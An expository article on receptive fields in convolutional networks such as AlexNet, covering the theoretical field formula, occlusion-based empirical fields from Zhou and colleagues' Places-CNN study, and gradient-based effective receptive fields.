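# Empirical receptive fields and object detectors in convolutional networks, and how they are used to draw connections between units

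## Units, layers and the theoretical receptive field

A convolutional neural network is a neural network, used mostly on images, in which every layer applies a set of small learned filters at each position of its input. The first layer takes in pixels, each later layer takes in the previous layer's output, and the last layer gives a score to every category in the training data. Training adjusts the filters to make these scores accurate, without specifying what each filter should detect. A filter in a middle layer may therefore respond to wheels, to grass or to a pattern that has no name, and researchers have to find out which after training.

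Each filter response deep in the network depends on a limited patch of pixels, called its *receptive field*. The *theoretical receptive field* is the largest patch that the network's connections allow, and we can calculate it from the layer sizes. The region that measurably affects the response is usually much smaller.

### What a convolutional layer computes

A filter, also called a kernel, is a small grid of weights. The layer places the grid over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight over it, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. It then moves the grid and repeats the calculation. The distance between one placement and the next is the *stride*, and the grid of results is the filter's *feature map*.

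A filter with the three weights −1, 0 and 1 slides along a row of pixels with brightness 10, 10, 10, 80, 80. On the first three pixels the result is −10 + 0 + 10 = 0. One step along, it is −10 + 0 + 80 = 70, and after another step it is 70 again. The filter responds where the row turns from dark to bright. With the order of the pixels reversed, the row turns from bright to dark, and the result there is −70.

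Most networks then pass each result through a function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so f(x) = max(0, x). With ReLU, the example filter responds to one direction of edge and gives zero for the other. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, chose ReLU because it speeds up training. A small test network with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times faster than the same network with the older tanh function. Their large network, known as AlexNet, won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of images (its top-5 error), against 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, and three further layers whose units are not arranged by position.

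*Pooling* layers follow some of the convolutional layers. A max-pooling layer has no weights. It slides a window over each feature map separately and keeps the largest value in each window, which makes the map coarser and discards the maximum's exact position. AlexNet pools after conv1, conv2 and conv5, with a 3×3 window and a stride of 2, so neighbouring windows overlap.

A colour image has three values per pixel, and a filter extends through all three, so each of AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights and a bias. In later layers, a filter's depth is the number of feature maps in the layer below. A filter uses the same weights at every position, so a filter for dark-to-bright edges responds to the same edge in the top left corner and in the middle. It therefore makes sense to count one filter as one *unit*, however many positions its map has. Krizhevsky and colleagues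 instead counted every position as a separate neuron when they gave AlexNet 650,000 neurons. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, list 256 units for conv5, each with a 13 × 13 map. That makes 256 × 169 = 43,264 positions, which is the number of neurons Krizhevsky and colleagues give for the same layer.

The computation fits in one line. For unit j at position p, before the ReLU:

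z_j(p) = b_j + Σ_i Σ_d w_ji(d) · a_i(p + d)

Here b_j is the bias of unit j, i runs over the units of the layer below, d runs over the offsets that the filter covers (nine for a 3×3 filter), a_i(p + d) is the activation of unit i at the shifted position, and w_ji(d) is the learned weight. The activation of unit j is a_j(p) = max(0, z_j(p)). With a stride s greater than 1, position p in this layer corresponds to position s·p in the layer below, so a_i(p + d) becomes a_i(s·p + d).

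Two details of this line matter when drawing units as nodes and connecting them. First, the connection from unit i to unit j is a grid of weights, 3×3 between conv3 and conv4 and 5×5 between conv1 and conv2, and the grid can contain both positive and negative weights. Second, the sum over i need not include every unit in the layer below. Krizhevsky and colleagues split AlexNet across two graphics processors, because one did not have enough memory, and let conv2, conv4 and conv5 take input only from the maps on the same processor. A conv5 filter in that design has 3 × 3 × 192 weights although conv4 has 384 units, so half of all pairs of conv4 and conv5 units have no connection.

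AlexNet also normalises the outputs of conv1 and conv2, dividing each activation by a quantity that grows with the squared activations of neighbouring maps at the same position. This does not enlarge a unit's theoretical receptive field, but it makes the unit's output depend on units in neighbouring maps, and that dependence is not visible in the weights.

### A term from the physiology of vision

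In neuroscience, the receptive field of a visual neuron is the region in which a stimulus changes the neuron's firing. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used the term in the titles of their 1959 and 1962 papers on the cat's visual cortex, which Li, Johnson and Yeung (2017) mention in their lecture slides on convolutional networks. Hubel and Wiesel distinguished simple cells, which respond to a feature at a particular place, from complex cells, which tolerate some shift in its position. Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1980 copied this arrangement in a computer model. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech describe it as alternating layers of simple cells, which have modifiable parameters, and complex cells, which pool. AlexNet alternates convolution and pooling in much the same way, and *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compares a max-pooling unit to a complex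 cell that responds to the most active simple cell in a small neighbourhood.

The similarity extends to size. *Neural encoding with affine feature response transforms* (2025) reports that when AlexNet's convolutional layers were fitted to recordings from the visual areas V1, V4 and IT, the fitted models selected larger image regions for the deeper areas. However, physiologists cannot determine the full wiring of a cortex, so they have always had to measure receptive fields. The wiring of an artificial network is known exactly, so a receptive field can also be defined from the network's structure alone.

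### The theoretical receptive field of AlexNet

*Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (Long, Zhang and Darrell, 2014) defines the receptive field of a unit at a given position as the set of input pixels that are "path-connected" to it, meaning that some chain of filters and pooling windows leads from each pixel to the unit.

To find the size, start with a single pixel and go up layer by layer. Suppose that one value in layer k − 1 has a field r_(k−1) pixels wide, and that layer k has a kernel f_k positions wide. The first position under the kernel contributes r_(k−1) pixels. Every further position lies one step along in the map below, and one step in that map corresponds to several pixels in the image, namely the product of all the strides so far. Each of the remaining f_k − 1 positions therefore adds that many new pixels. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive,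 and Projective Fields of Neurons*, write the rule as

r_k = r_(k−1) + (f_k − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(k−1), with r_0 = 1.

A layer's own stride has no effect on its own field; it enlarges the steps of everything above. Pooling layers count like any other layer, and a ReLU, which acts on one value at a time, counts as a kernel of width 1 and adds nothing. For AlexNet the rule gives:

| Layer | Kernel width | Stride | Product of earlier strides | Pixels added | Field width | Units | Feature map |
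|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 96 | 55×55 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 19 | 96 | 27×27 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 32 | 51 | 256 | 27×27 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 67 | 256 | 13×13 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 99 | 384 | 13×13 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 131 | 384 | 13×13 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 163 | 256 | 13×13 |
| pool5 | 3 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 195 | 256 | 6×6 |

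Zhou and colleagues report theoretical receptive field widths of 19, 67, 99, 131 and 195 pixels for pool1, pool2, conv3, conv4 and pool5. A 3×3 filter in conv3 adds 32 pixels to the field, while the 11×11 filter in conv1 adds 10, because the strides have multiplied to 16 by conv3. Long and colleagues give the width of the input image as 227 pixels. (Krizhevsky and colleagues print 224, but an 11-pixel filter with stride 4 and no padding has exactly 55 positions across 227 pixels.) A pool5 unit at a single position can therefore depend on a 195-pixel square, which covers nearly three quarters of the image's area.

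Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, do the same calculation downwards. They start from one output value and count the positions it depends on in each map below, using r_(l−1) = s_l · r_l + (k_l − s_l), where k_l is the kernel width. For one pool5 value in AlexNet, this gives 3 positions in conv5, then 5, 7, 9, 19, 23 and 47 in the maps below, and finally 195 pixels. The 9 is at pool2, so one pool5 value depends on a 9×9 block of that 13×13 map.

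These numbers depend on the kernel sizes and strides. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) lists 15, 55, 87, 119 and 167 pixels for the same layers of a network also derived from AlexNet. The rule gives these sizes if the pooling windows are 2×2 instead of 3×3, so comparing field sizes between papers requires checking the pooling first.

### Where the definition strains

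A filter near the border of the image would extend past the edge, so networks usually add *padding*, a frame of zeros around the map. The receptive field then extends into this frame. The effect is large in AlexNet. Araujo and colleagues give their version of the network an effective padding of 64 pixels, and the map sizes in the table imply the same figure. If the pixels along one side of a 227-pixel image are numbered from 0 to 226, the six pool5 positions along that side have fields from −64 to 130, −32 to 162, 0 to 194, 32 to 226, 64 to 258 and 96 to 290. Only the middle two lie wholly inside the image. Of the 36 positions in the pool5 map, four therefore have a complete field of 195×195 real pixels, while a corner position has 131×131.

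The zeros used in padding carry no information about the image, but they can distort the result. Lan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency*, found zero padding unsuitable for simulated materials whose opposite edges join up, because it reduced accuracy at the borders. They replaced it with periodic padding, which fills the frame with values from the opposite side of the image. The receptive field of a border position then consists of pieces at two opposite edges.

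Fields may also have holes. A layer whose stride exceeds its kernel width skips some positions, and a *dilated* convolution is designed with gaps between its weights. A kernel of width k with dilation α spans α(k − 1) + 1 positions but has k weights per row. The rule gives the span from the first pixel to the last, including any holes, while Long and colleagues' definition by connecting paths would leave out the pixels in the holes. The two agree for AlexNet because its fields have no holes.

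The theoretical receptive field is no longer useful in the *fully connected* layers. Each of the 4,096 units in fc6, the layer after pool5, has a weight for every one of the 6 × 6 × 256 values in pool5. If we treat fc6 as a convolution with a 6 × 6 kernel, the rule gives a receptive field of 195 + 5 × 32 = 355 pixels, which is wider than the image. Every unit from fc6 upwards can depend on every pixel, and its map has a single position, so position in the map no longer indicates a location in the image.

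Many later networks have *skip connections*, which carry a layer's input past one or more layers and add it back in further up. A pixel can then reach a unit by several routes, each with its own receptive field. Araujo and colleagues show that the unit's overall field is the largest of these, provided that the routes are aligned, meaning that they centre on the same pixel and have the same total stride. Without alignment, even the size of the field can vary with position. In their small example, one output value depends on six inputs and its neighbour on five. They calculate a field of 483 pixels for ResNet-50, a standard network with skip connections, and 1,507 for the 152-layer version. In the newer networks they examined, the field of the last convolutional layer usually covers the entire image, so for those layers the theoretical size doesn't rule out any pixels.

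A layer that averages each feature map over all its positions also extends the theoretical receptive field to the whole image, and does so in one step. If such a layer were placed directly on AlexNet's pool1, each average would depend on every pixel, since the fields of the 27×27 positions tile the whole image, but no average could reflect a pattern more than 19 pixels wide. The theoretical field is the area of the image that a unit depends on, which can be much larger than any pattern the unit can pick out. Batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations, uses statistics from all the activations in a layer during training, so by Araujo and colleagues' reckoning it also extends the field to the whole image. In the finished network the statistics are fixed constants, and the field returns to the size set by the kernels and strides.

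### A bound on influence

Changing pixels outside the theoretical receptive field of a convolutional unit at a given position does not change the unit's activation there, while changing pixels inside the field may or may not change it. The recursion does not use the learned weights, so networks with the same design have the same theoretical receptive fields, whether they are trained, untrained with random weights, or trained on entirely different tasks. A pixel counts as part of the field even if every weight on the paths from it to the unit is zero.

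Even before training, the middle of the field is likely to matter more than the edge, because more paths connect it to the output. For example, two stacked filters, each three pixels wide with stride 1, have a field five pixels wide, and the pixels across it have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths to the output. In two dimensions, the central pixel has nine paths and each corner pixel has one.

Long and colleagues found evidence that activations in trained networks carry information about location at a much finer scale than their receptive fields. They took an image, computed a layer's activations at each position, searched at least a million patches from other images for the most similar activations, and pasted the centre of the match into the image as a 16×16 square. The tyres of a bicycle and the eyes and nose of a cat reappeared in their proper places, though with other colours and shapes. If each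 unit's response had mixed together everything in its field, which was at least 99 pixels wide, the pasted squares would have come from anywhere in that field. In a second test, they used the activations at a single position to predict which part of an object was there, such as an eye or a wheel. The conv4 activations, with a field of 131 pixels, gave 56% mean accuracy over twenty object categories, against 51% for the best setting of SIFT, a hand-designed description of local image structure. These results make it unlikely that the influential region fills the theoretical field evenly, though they don't measure its size.

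The usual term for that smaller region, "effective receptive field", has two meanings in the literature. Le and Borji use it for the whole area of the image that can possibly influence a neuron, which is the theoretical receptive field; plain "receptive field" in their paper means only the patch of the previous layer that a filter covers. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, use it for the part of the theoretical field whose pixels have a non-negligible impact, which they define through gradients. The effective field of an AlexNet pool5 unit is 195 pixels wide by definition in the first sense, but in the second it has to be measured and can be at most 195 pixels wide. Araujo and colleagues follow the second usage, as do Lan and colleagues in 2025. Le and Borji complain that computer-vision authors confuse the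 terms, and an "effective" size is hard to interpret without knowing how the paper obtained it.

### Two networks and three sets of images

Because the wiring alone leaves so much undetermined, it is more informative to compare networks that have the same wiring but learned different things. Zhou and colleagues at MIT used two such networks, both with the AlexNet design and both trained from scratch.

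Yangqing Jia trained *ImageNet-CNN* to name objects, using 1.3 million images from the 1,000 ImageNet categories in the annual contest. The full ImageNet collection has over 15 million images in roughly 22,000 categories, labeled by paid workers on the web. The network's top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which its highest-scoring category is correct, is 57.4%.

*Places-CNN* classifies scenes such as bedrooms, art galleries and amusement parks. It was trained on 2.4 million images in 205 scene categories from the Places database, and its top-1 accuracy is 50.0%. Each training image is labeled with its scene category but not with the objects in it, so a picture of a bedroom has the label "bedroom" but no label for the bed.

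The accuracies of 57.4% and 50.0% are for different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the networks. On the scene task, a simple classifier using ImageNet-CNN's activations reached 40.8%.

The third collection, the SUN database, supplied images for examining the trained networks. It includes 8,220 images from the same 205 scene categories in which people have outlined and named the objects. None of its images duplicate those in Places. Researchers can use the outlines to check whether a unit's strong activations fall on beds specifically or anywhere in bedrooms.

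Zhou and colleagues first ran about 200,000 images through ImageNet-CNN and Places-CNN, roughly half of them object pictures from ImageNet's test set and half scenes from SUN. For each layer of each network, they picked out the 100 images with the highest average activation. The networks hardly differed at pool2, where 55 of the top 100 images for ImageNet-CNN and 47 for Places-CNN came from ImageNet. They diverged from conv4 on, and at fc7, the second fully connected layer, the counts were 78 and 24. The two networks have identical theoretical receptive fields at every layer, so the difference must come from the weights.

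An average over a whole layer cannot show which units are responsible. To understand a single unit, we need to know which part of the image actually changes its activation, what kind of thing it responds to, and which units in the layer below drive it. The theoretical receptive field sets an upper limit on that part of the image, and the SUN outlines can be used to test claims about what the unit responds to. The weights w_ji(d) connecting it to the layer below are all known, but a weight has an effect only when the lower unit is active.

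## The empirical receptive field, measured by covering parts of the image

If a unit's activation changes when we cover part of an image, the unit depends on something in the covered part. Covering one small area after another gives a map of the areas that affect the unit in that image, and averaging these maps over many images gives the unit's *empirical receptive field*. Zhou and colleagues measured it for the units of Places-CNN and ImageNet-CNN. They expected it to be smaller than the theoretical field and more informative about what each unit had learned.

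### Earlier experiments with reduced and covered images

The idea comes partly from neuroscience. Keiji Tanaka, whose 1993 article Zhou and colleagues cite, simplified the pictures he showed to monkeys while recording from cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. If he could remove a part without weakening a cell's response, the cell did not depend on that part.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across test images for a network close to AlexNet. For each position of the square, they recorded the total activation of one feature map in layer 5 and the probability of the correct class. The occlusion map for a unit can differ from the one for the class probability, which depends on many units. In a photograph of a car, the feature map with the strongest response depended on lettering, while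 the class probability was most sensitive to a wheel. In another photograph, the strongest feature map responded to faces, but the probability of the correct class depended on a dog.

They also used the grey square to check another of their techniques, *deconvolution*, which works backwards from one activation to the pixels. It sets all other activations in the layer to zero, undoes each pooling step by putting values back where the maxima had been, removes negative values and applies the layer's filters in flipped form. It repeats this layer by layer until it produces a pattern in the image. For one layer-5 unit, the image patches with the strongest activations seemed to have little in common, but the patterns showed that the unit responded to the grass in the background. When the square covered the region of such a pattern, the activation dropped sharply, so the two techniques identified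 the same location. Zhou and colleagues considered their method simpler than deconvolution because it only requires running the network on altered images.

Physiologists often map a receptive field by showing spots or bars of light on a plain background instead, but this works poorly for deeper units. Fu (2023), in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, presented 33,984 black and white bars to the units of AlexNet. Every unit responded more strongly to its best photograph than to any bar, and for most units the best bar produced less than half the average response to the top ten photographs. In conv2, the horizontal centres of the fields mapped with bars correlated at 0.81 with those from a gradient method, but the correlation fell quickly in deeper layers. One conv3 unit responds to a magenta spot near the middle of its field, but mapping with black and white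 bars put its field off to the right. Covering parts of a photograph avoids this problem because the photograph already excites the unit.

### The procedure

Zhou and colleagues again used about 200,000 images of scenes and objects, and for each unit they selected the K images that activated it most. *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics of Human Visual Object Recognition* (Cichy, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) used the same procedure with K = 25. It compared a network of the AlexNet design with recordings of human brain activity. Three of its authors had also worked on the 2014 paper.

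Zhou and colleagues then covered each of the K images in many places, one at a time. They pasted an 11×11 patch of random pixels into a copy of the image, made another copy with the patch 3 pixels further along, and so on over the whole image. A side of 227 pixels has room for (227 − 11)/3 + 1 = 73 placements, which makes 73 × 73 = 5,329 copies per image. They give the number as about 5,000.

They ran every copy through the network and recorded how the unit's activation differed from its activation on the original. For image n and a patch centred on pixel q, the difference is

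D_n(q) = a(x_n) − a(x_n with the patch at q).

Here x_n is the original image and a is the unit's activation, most naturally taken at the feature-map position where it was highest on the original image. The grid of these differences is the unit's *discrepancy map* for that image. Its values are large where the patch hid something the activation depended on.

Discrepancy maps from different images do not line up. A lamp may stand on the left in one photograph and on the right in another, and a plain average would smear the two. The procedure therefore shifts each map so that the position of the unit's strongest activation lies in the middle. In AlexNet, the six pool5 positions along one side have fields centred on pixels 33, 65, 97, 129, 161 and 193. If the activation is highest at the position centred on pixel 65, the map has to move 48 pixels to the right to bring this point to the middle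 of the image, pixel 113. The empirical receptive field is then the average of the shifted maps:

F(u) = (1/K) · Σ_n D_n(c_n + u),

where c_n is the centre pixel for image n and u is the offset from it. F describes the unit and no longer any particular image.

Pooling makes the re-centring inexact. A pool5 value is the largest of nine conv5 values whose receptive fields are spaced 16 pixels apart, so the feature that produced it may be up to 16 pixels off centre in any direction. This makes the averaged map somewhat wider than the map for a single image.

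Positions at the border, whose fields extend into the padding, cause a smaller error. The script *occluder discrepancy* (Fu, 2022) makes such maps and leaves the part outside the image at zero, which lowers the average there. But even the outermost pool5 position is centred 33 pixels from the edge, so this affects only about the last three pixels of a field 72 pixels wide.

The procedure is slow. With K = 25, one unit requires 25 × 5,329 = 133,225 runs of the network, and the 256 units of pool5 may require 34 million. Fu reduced the number by covering only the part of the image inside the theoretical field and scaling the patch to a tenth of the field's width, with a step of half the patch. For a conv5 unit, whose theoretical field is 163 pixels wide, this gives a 16-pixel patch, a step of 8 pixels and 361 copies per image.

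### The measured sizes

Zhou and colleagues treated every field as a square and reported the length of its side in pixels. The last two columns below show the Places-CNN figures divided by the theoretical ones.

| Layer | Theoretical | Places-CNN | ImageNet-CNN | Share of side | Share of area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 | 94% | 88% |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 | 56% | 31% |
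| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 | 53% | 28% |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 | 46% | 21% |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 | 37% | 14% |

A pool5 unit at one position could depend on nearly three quarters of the image, but its empirical field covers about a tenth of the image. Empirical fields grow with depth, but more slowly than theoretical ones. Between conv4 and pool5, the theoretical width increases by 64 pixels, while the empirical width in Places-CNN increases by 12.

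Receptive field size varies a good deal between units in the same layer, so the mean is a poor substitute for measuring a particular unit. At pool5 the mean width is 72 pixels and the spread is 20, so fields one spread below and above the mean are 52 and 92 pixels wide.

The two networks have nearly the same mean field sizes. The largest gap is 1.7 pixels, at pool5. If the spreads are standard deviations over the units of a layer, none of the five gaps exceeds one and a half standard errors. Yet from conv4 on, the two networks respond most strongly to quite different images, so larger fields do not explain why Places-CNN responds to scenes. The table includes no untrained network, so it cannot be used to separate the effect of the wiring from that of training on photographs.

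### Cutting out the region behind an activation

Once we know a unit's field, we can use it to mark the part of an image that the unit probably responded to, without covering anything. Cichy and colleagues describe the calculation. They run the image through the network once and take the unit's feature map. At every position in the map they place a copy of the unit's field on the image, multiplied by the activation at that position, and then add up all the copies:

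M(x) = Σ_p a(p) · F(x − c(p)),

where c(p) is the image pixel at the centre of position p. They keep the pixels where M is at least 50% of its maximum.

Suppose a pool5 unit responds to lamps, its field is flat and 72 pixels wide, and its activations along one row of an image are 10, 6 and 4 at the positions centred on pixels 65, 97 and 193. The copies of the field then extend from 29 to 101, from 61 to 133 and from 157 to the edge. The first two overlap between 61 and 101, where the sum reaches 16. A cut-off of 50% of this maximum is 8, so only pixels 29 to 101 remain. The lamp on the right, with its activation of 4, disappears from the cut-out even though the unit responded to it. A cut-off of 25% would have kept it.

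Adding up the copies favours places where neighbouring positions are active together, so two adjacent activations of 6 can outweigh a single 10. Because the cut-off is relative to the maximum in the same image, some region survives even if the unit barely responds. This isn't a problem for the top images, which are chosen because the unit responds strongly to them, but for an arbitrary image we also need to know the size of the activation.

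The cut-outs are also coarse. Each one consists of copies of a single averaged field, placed 32 pixels apart at pool5, so its outline does not match the lamp's. A discrepancy map for that particular image would show more directly what the activation depended on, but it would take some 5,000 more runs.

Even so, the cut-outs narrow down what the top images have in common. Zhou and colleagues found that the regions became more meaningful to people in deeper layers, and later paid workers to name what a unit's cut-outs shared. The survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) shows the same method applied to networks whose training encourages each filter to respond to a single part of an object, such as an animal's head.

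### Units for which covering misleads

Covering one place at a time works best for a unit that responds to one compact feature. Simple invented units show what happens otherwise.

A unit that responds to wheels might output the larger of two values, one for each wheel of a small bicycle inside its field. If both values are 10, covering either wheel leaves the output at 10, so the discrepancy map is blank even though the unit depends only on wheels. If the values are 10 and 9, covering the stronger wheel lowers the activation by only 1, which greatly understates its importance, and covering the weaker one changes nothing. AlexNet's max-pooling layers take a maximum in the same way. Covering two places at once would reveal both wheels, but 5,329 placements make about 14 million pairs for each image.

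How we summarise the feature map also matters. Fu reads the activation at one fixed position, so a second wheel can mask the effect of covering the first only if it lies inside that position's field. The example in *Occluder Map*, from the documentation of the DNNBrain software toolbox, uses the maximum. If this is the maximum over the whole feature map, a second wheel anywhere in the photograph can mask the effect. Zeiler and Fergus summed the whole feature map. Covering either wheel then lowers the total, but the resulting map mixes the fields of several positions, so it has no single point to re-centre on. Zhou and colleagues write only that they recorded the change in activation.

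Inhibition is harder to detect. For example, a unit's activation might be C − S, where C measures a bright spot in the centre and S measures any pattern around it. The images that activate it most have a bright spot and almost nothing around it, because a pattern there would lower the activation. Covering the empty surroundings with a plain grey patch leaves S near zero, so the map shows only the centre. Covering them with random noise adds a pattern, which raises S and lowers the activation. The surroundings then appear in the map as if the patch had hidden something that excites the unit.

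In an image with a pattern around the spot, covering the pattern raises the activation, so D is negative. Increases and decreases may then cancel in the average. Fu avoided this by taking the absolute value of each change, but the resulting map no longer shows which areas excite the unit and which suppress it. To find suppression, he also examined the images that produced the most negative responses before the ReLU. One conv2 unit in AlexNet responded to bright objects towards the upper left of its field, and responded more weakly when objects appeared in the middle.

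A unit may also require two separate parts. Suppose a unit responds to a pair of headlights 60 pixels apart, with each headlight contributing 10 and a bias of −10, so that the activation is 10. Covering either headlight reduces it to zero. The map has two islands with nothing between them, and the two drops of 10 add up to twice the activation, so we can't read the map as dividing the activation among pixels. The size of such a field is also ambiguous. If each island is 20 pixels wide, a square that encloses both has a side of 80 pixels, while a square with the same area as the islands has a side of 28. The centre of mass can fall where the map is empty. Fu often found fields split into islands, though he suspects that the mapping methods cause some of this. If the top images show cars at different distances, the gap between the headlights varies too, and averaging the maps blurs the islands.

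The top images may also differ from the images in which the unit is usually active. With K = 25, the field depends on one image in 8,000. A unit might reach an activation of 100 for faces that fill its field and 30 for the small faces that appear in thousands of other pictures. The close-ups would determine its field, and the cut-outs from ordinary photographs would include a wide margin around each face. We could check for this by comparing the field with one measured on images with moderate activations.

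A unit can respond to several different things, even in the images that activate it most strongly. Zhang and Zhu note that a filter in a high layer may respond to both the head and the tail of an animal. Re-centring then places the heads and tails on top of each other, so the average field fits neither.

### Number of images, patch and cut-off

The value of K varies between implementations. Cichy and colleagues used 25, Fu used 100, and an M.Sc. student project in computer science used 10. Zhou and colleagues give no value. When K is small, the average has more random variation and the field depends on a few photographs, which may be near-duplicates. Increasing K reduces the random variation but includes weaker activations, which may have a different cause.

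The size of the patch limits how small a field we can measure. If a unit depends on a single pixel, every 11×11 patch that covers this pixel changes the unit's activation. The centres of these patches fill a square 11 pixels wide, so the map shows a field 11 pixels wide instead of 1. Fu at first marked the whole area of each patch, which blurred the map further. After his supervisor, Wyeth Bair, pointed this out, he marked only the centres.

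The 94% figure for pool1 is doubtful because an 11-pixel patch is very coarse for a theoretical field 19 pixels wide. If the cut-off was low, the patch may have added up to 10 pixels to the measured width at every layer. Subtracting 10 pixels throughout gives 41% of the theoretical width at pool1, 41% at pool2, 43% at conv3, 38% at conv4 and 32% at pool5. The fields would still be much smaller than the theoretical ones, but the patch would account for most of the steep fall from 94% to 37%. If the cut-off was half the maximum, the patch would add much less to fields wider than itself, and the fall would be largely real.

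A larger patch blurs the map more, but a small one can hide too little to affect the unit's activation. If a unit responds to the average texture of an area 60 pixels square, an 11×11 patch covers about 3% of that area, so the activation hardly changes wherever we put the patch.

The patch's contents also affect the result. A grey square removes detail but has sharp edges, which can excite edge detectors. Random pixels avoid large uniform areas but add fine detail. Fu points out that the response of a unit that detects fine detail may change little when noise replaces the original pattern, so an important area can look unimportant. His script also draws new noise for every placement, so neighbouring values in a map can differ by chance, and he smoothed the maps before comparing them. His occlusion maps nevertheless agreed almost perfectly with maps from a gradient method.

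The most serious gap concerns the cut-off. An averaged map usually fades out gradually, so we have to decide where it ends before we can state its width. Physiologists had the same problem. According to Fu, Haldan Hartline, who first applied the idea of a receptive field to vision in the 1930s, found a field's exact boundary hard to define because it varied with the brightness of the light and the adaptation of the retina.

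Zhou and colleagues do not state what cut-off they used for their sizes. Cichy and colleagues report a cut-off of 50%, but it is for cutting regions out of images, not for measuring the width of the field. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where both groups worked, lists a toolkit for segmenting images by unit on its page for the Places database, along with sample code that uses a unit's "synthetic receptive field". Anyone who wants to reproduce the table would have to look for the cut-off there. Fu used half the maximum as the cut-off when he measured how much two maps overlap.

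The choice of cutoff can change the measured size considerably. Fu found that most fields in AlexNet's conv3 to conv5 resemble a two-dimensional bell curve, which is 1.82 times as wide at 10% of its height as at 50%. If the 72 pixels at pool5 are the width at half the maximum, the same field is 131 pixels wide at a tenth of the maximum, or 67% of the theoretical width instead of 37%. If they are the width at a tenth of the maximum, the width at half is about 40 pixels. Zhang and Zhu's description of the method as accurate is fair for the field's location but overstates how well it measures size. Comparing sizes between Places-CNN and ImageNet-CNN is safer, since the same cutoff was presumably used for both.

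## The effective receptive field, measured with gradients

Covering parts of an image tests one place at a time, but a single calculation can give the derivative of a unit's activation with respect to every pixel. Each derivative is the rate at which the activation changes when that pixel changes slightly. Luo and colleagues used these derivatives to decide which pixels have enough influence to belong to the *effective receptive field*. If y is the activation at the central position of a layer and x_ij is the pixel in row i and column j, the pixel's influence is ∂y/∂x_ij.

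We compute these derivatives with backpropagation, as in training. After running an image through the network, we put a 1 at the central position of the chosen layer and a 0 everywhere else, then pass these values back through the filters. The values that reach the image are the derivatives. This takes one forward and one backward pass per image, whereas covering takes thousands of forward passes. The derivatives depend on the image as well as the weights, so we average them over many images to get a stable map.

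### Counting the paths

Suppose a row of pixels passes through a stack of n layers, each with a single filter k positions wide, a stride of 1, weights all equal to 1 and no ReLU. Each path from a pixel to the output contributes the product of the weights along it, which is 1, so the derivative of the output with respect to a pixel is the number of paths between them.

With k = 3, a path moves one pixel left, stays in place or moves one pixel right at every layer. A pixel t positions from the centre reaches the output only by paths whose moves add to t. The path counts across the field are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1 for three layers and 1, 4, 10, 16, 19, 16, 10, 4, 1 for four. Each count is the sum of up to three neighbouring counts in the previous row, and backpropagation performs the same addition when it passes the derivatives down one layer.

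Dividing the counts by their total, kⁿ, turns them into probabilities. They are the probabilities that n random moves, each equally likely to be any of the k possible ones, add up to t. By the central limit theorem, such a sum approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve, as n grows. One move has a variance of (k² − 1)/12 and the variances of independent moves add, so the standard deviation is

σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12).

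For 20 layers with k = 3, each move has a variance of 2/3, the sum has a variance of 13.3, and σ is 3.65 pixels. The theoretical field is 41 pixels wide. Its central pixel has about 377 million paths to the output, compared with one for the pixel at either end. The middle 15 pixels hold about 96% of the influence. In a two-dimensional image, the vertical and horizontal moves are independent, so the central 15×15 square holds about 92% of the influence in 13% of the field's area.

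Increasing the depth from 20 layers to 80 doubles σ to 7.3 pixels but nearly quadruples the width of the theoretical field, to 161. In general, σ grows with √n and the theoretical field with n, so the effective share of the field's width shrinks as 1/√n. For the same theoretical field, wider kernels give a larger σ than extra layers do. Four layers with kernels 11 wide have the same theoretical field as the 20-layer network, 41 pixels, but their σ is 6.3.

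Luo and colleagues conclude that much local information survives many layers of convolution. This agrees with Long and colleagues' patch-pasting experiment.

### Random weights and ReLUs

Real filters contain positive and negative weights, so the contributions of different paths can cancel. Suppose every weight is an independent random number with mean zero and variance C. The derivative for each pixel then averages to zero over many such networks, but Luo and colleagues show that its variance passes down the layers just as the path counts do. At each layer, the variance at a position is C times the sum of the variances at the k × k positions it feeds into. The factor Cⁿ scales the whole map without changing its shape, so the average squared derivative follows the same Gaussian as before.

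The typical size of the derivative is the square root of its variance, and the square root of a Gaussian is a Gaussian 1.41 times as wide. A map of absolute derivatives is therefore wider than a map of squared derivatives for the same network. In the 20-layer example, σ is 5.2 pixels for the absolute derivatives and 3.65 pixels for the squared derivatives.

A filter's weights can also be unequal. If they are positive and add up to 1, they are the probabilities of the moves, and σ is √n times the standard deviation of one move. A filter with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ gives a narrower field than one with three equal weights.

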